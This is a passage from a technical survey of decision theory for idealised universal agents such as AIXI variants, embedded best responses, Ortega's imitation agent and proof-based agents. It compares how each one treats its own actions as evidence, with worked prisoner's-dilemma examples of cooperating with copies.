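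Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about policies only on actions and its beliefs about environments only on percepts, so it learns nothing about the environment from its own actions. Wyeth shows that this separation makes surprisingly little difference given a reflective oracle, because the joint prior and the prior with separate mixtures then give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. But the constant can be very large, and it may determine what an agent does in a single game against a copy of itself.

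### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues build their theory around such games. Each hypothesis is a universe that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and to the percepts that follow. A universe may contain other agents that are learning about this agent. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates its beliefs on both actions and percepts. The main version, the embedded best response, plans its whole future under the resulting predictions. Other versions plan k steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own actions after that.

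In each universe, simultaneous moves are independent, so no player's move causes another's. The moves are linked only in the agent's beliefs. An agent that isn't sure which universe it is in can take its own move as evidence for universes where the other player moves the same way. Meulemans and colleagues write that such agents act "as if their actions decide which universe they live in". The agent's later percepts then rule out universes that don't fit them.

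#### Similarity as shared information

Let π be the agent's policy in some universe and ν the rest of that universe, including any other players. Meulemans and colleagues measure how similar the two are by comparing the universe's prior weight with the weight it would have if π and ν were independent:

$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Averaged over all universes, S is the mutual information between π and ν, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

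For example, suppose each of two players either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability. Under the prior, the second player is a copy of the first with probability 1/2, and otherwise the two are independent. The universe where both cooperate has a weight of 0.375, compared with 0.25 under independence, so S is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. Each universe where they differ has a weight of 0.125, so S is −1 bit. The weighted average of S over all four universes is about 0.19 bits. If the players were certain to be copies, it would be 1 bit.

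Under a universal prior, this kind of similarity corresponds to how well two programs compress together. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe can include a second copy for perhaps 20 more bits by running the same code again. Including a particular unrelated agent of equal complexity would take 1,000 more bits, so the universe with the copy has about 2^980 times the weight of the universe with that unrelated agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always gives positive mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment.

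Programs that compress well together can behave differently. For example, a program that runs the agent's code and returns the opposite action needs only a few bits beyond the agent's code. This difference in behavior is harmless because the agent can use any predictable relation between the two programs, just as a proof-based agent can.

#### Discovering a copy

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation plays no role. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over policies.

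If the other player is a copy, cooperating brings 2 and defecting 1. If it is independent, defecting is better by 1 whatever it does. The agent therefore cooperates when the probability of a copy is above 1/2. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy defects in the first k rounds against an opponent that also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

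The probability that the two agents are copies rises because unrelated policies would defect together only by coincidence, while copies always match. Suppose α is 0.1, the policy "always defect" has a prior weight of 0.05, and the other policies that would fit the record lose half their weight each round.

| Mutual defections so far | m_k | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | defect |
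| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | cooperate |

Both cooperate from the fifth round on. If "always defect" had a weight of 0.2 instead, m_k would never fall below 0.2 and the probability of a copy would never exceed 0.36, so both would defect forever.

The outcome thus depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a large α, since a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. But that comparison involves only one particular stranger, whereas 1 − α is the combined weight of the very many possible strangers. "Always defect" is also a very short program. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, and whether the agents cooperate may depend on the choice of universal machine.

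An agent that uses its own actions only as inputs can reach the same result, with the same threshold, if its prior gives weight α to a mirror environment. But it would wrongly believe that its move causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues think a large weight is also harder to justify for an ad hoc mirror than for a copy.

#### Near-copies

The policies in this example are deterministic, so a single mismatch would reduce the probability that the other player is an exact copy to zero. The prior contains no hypothesis between an exact copy and an unrelated player, so the agent would go back to defecting.

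A universal prior contains intermediate cases, such as a universe that stores the agent's program once and adds a list of changes for the second player. If the changes take 20 bits to describe, this universe starts with about a millionth of the exact copy's weight. One mismatch rules out the exact copy. The near-copy can then become the leading hypothesis if it predicts the opponent better than unrelated programs do.

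Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and y the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. The agent's expected payoff is 2x for cooperating and 1 + 2y for defecting, so cooperation is better when x − y is above 1/2. If the other player matches the agent's action 90% of the time, x is 0.9 and y is 0.1. The difference is 0.8, so the agent cooperates, and it needs no proof about the particular decision. If the other player is unrelated to the agent and cooperates 90% of the time, x and y are both 0.9, so the difference is 0 and the agent defects.

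Past play may not determine y, however. After many rounds in which the agent always cooperated, x can be read from the record as how often the opponent cooperated alongside it, but y depends on which universes the prior favors.

#### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player considering a deviation holds the other players' strategies fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium in which a player's deviation can be evidence about the others. In one of them, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each player responds optimally to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is such an equilibrium if each player believes that the other cooperates exactly when it does itself.

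An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs about deviations with a shared rule for what a deviation would reveal about the other players. The rule might reflect a real constraint, such as a researcher forcing all the agents in an experiment to use the same parameters, or animals meeting mostly relatives who share their genes. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, since the rule can be that deviations reveal nothing.

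The convergence theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior must include the actual universe, with the agent in it. This is hard to guarantee because the agent's policy depends on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues meet the requirement with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses can use the predictor itself. Every action must also keep a positive probability. In repeated games where players see one another's moves and know their own payoffs, the agents then come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all have the same prior, they also approach an embedded equilibrium.

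In more general environments, where the agents must learn their rewards from percepts, the guarantee is much weaker. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent that expects disaster after any deviation from its policy can get stuck with that policy, as AIXI can with a bad prior.

### Treating actions as interventions

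Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, also starts from a universal prior over complete interaction histories, but he doesn't let an agent learn about the world from its own choices. The weight of a program p depends only on how well it predicted the percepts:

$$w(p\mid h)\;\propto\;w(p)\prod_{k}\nu_p(e_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Here h_{<k} is the history before step k. At each step the agent draws a program at random according to these weights and takes the action that program predicts, so it doesn't maximize reward either.

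Rich and Poor show why the updating rule matters for such an agent. The agent first draws either universe with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 0.5. Suppose it goes left, and ignore the reward that follows. If the agent counted its own action as evidence, the weight of Rich would rise to 0.9, and it would go left next time with probability 0.82. It would have become more confident about the world after a random choice, without receiving any information from the world. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay at 1/2 until a percept arrives.

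Ortega's main theorem compares the agent's actions with what the world would have written in its place, such as how a teacher would have continued a demonstration. If the world sometimes reveals such continuations and the target is computable and deterministic, the expected number of mismatches is finite. The agent can learn this way to maximize rewards, or to follow demonstrations or instructions that mention no reward.

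In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture of joint hypotheses that also updates only on percepts. It gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's prior gives it. It therefore learns the environment that repeats the agent's action, whatever the agent does, and avoids joint AIXI's failure. But because actions are not evidence, an agent's move does not make universes where a copy happens to move the same way more probable. Hypotheses that treat the two moves as independent therefore add nothing to the difference between x and y. An agent that maximized its payoff under this mixture would defect against its twin unless the mixture gave enough weight to the hypotheses it contains that link the percept to the action, such as a mirror environment. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the mixture seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision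 theory.

### Conditioning on an action and proving what it implies

Demski's agent evaluates an action by what it can prove from the assumption that it takes the action, while an agent with a joint prior evaluates the action by what it should expect given that it has taken it. Both can cooperate with a copy of themselves, but their decisions differ in other cases.

| Case | Proof of an implication | Conditioning on the action | Action as an intervention |
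|---|---|---|---|
| Known exact copy | cooperates if it finds a proof of equivalence | cooperates | defects |
| Deterministic near-copy that matches in 90% of decisions | usually defects | cooperates | defects |
| Rich and Poor | goes right | goes left | goes right |
| Action the agent is certain not to take | every consequence is provable | undefined | defined |

(The last column describes an agent that maximizes reward using Ortega's updating rule, not his own imitating agent. It assumes that the agent's hypotheses treat simultaneous moves as independent.)

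#### Partial similarity

A proof either links two outputs or does not, so an agent that relies on proofs treats a near-copy it cannot analyze like an unrelated program. Conditioning can account for degrees of similarity without access to the other player's code, but it depends on estimates that may be wrong. A Bayesian agent can mistake a series of coincidences for similarity and cooperate with a player that would have cooperated anyway, whereas an agent that uses proofs in a sound theory never mistakes a different program for a copy.

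#### Actions with a probability near zero

An agent can condition on an action only if the action has positive probability, so Meulemans and colleagues require every history to have positive probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random meets this requirement. But if only that universe gives an action positive probability, the agent expects random percepts after taking it, however well it knows its environment.

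Suppose an agent is almost certain that it and its opponent will both cooperate. It might assign the remaining one-in-a-million probability either to both defecting or to its defecting alone. Given that it defects, it expects a payoff of 1 under the first belief and 3 under the second. A long record of mutual cooperation fits both beliefs almost equally well. Under the first, the agent keeps cooperating and never tests its belief, even if the opponent is a simple program that always cooperates. Under the second, the agent defects and finds out what the opponent does.

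The chicken rule protects the proof-based agent from a similar problem. With a sound theory and enough search time, the agent never proves in advance that it won't take a particular action, so it can still use the world's code to prove what an untaken action is worth. Against a program that always cooperates, it proves that defecting pays 3 without trying it. It needs the code and a short enough proof to do this. The agent with a joint prior can work from experience alone, but experience doesn't cover actions it never takes.

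Wyeth asks what would happen if self-reflective AIXI read its own source code and became nearly certain of its future decisions. The agent would never divide by zero, because its prior gives every finite history a positive probability. But how it would evaluate an action whose probability had fallen almost to zero is an open problem.

#### Evidence that is only a correlation

In Rich and Poor, going left is a sign of living in a rich universe but doesn't make the universe rich. The conditioning agent still goes left and gives up 0.1 reward in either universe. A proof-based agent goes right. If both universes run a program provably equal to the agent, going right adds 0.1 to the reward in each. If a universe contains a machine with a fixed tendency to go left, that machine isn't a copy of the agent, and its reward is the same whatever the agent does.

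A defender of conditioning can reply that the example misdescribes the agent. An agent that chooses by calculating expected rewards makes the same choice in both universes if it has the same beliefs and percepts in each. Once it has learned this about itself, it predicts the same action in both universes, so taking that action is no longer evidence for either. The convergence theorem supports this reply for actions the agent takes, since its predictions of its own behavior become accurate, but the theorem does not cover the actions it doesn't take. If the agent never goes right, its beliefs about going right may still come from odd universes in which only poor agents do so, and it may keep going left because of those beliefs.
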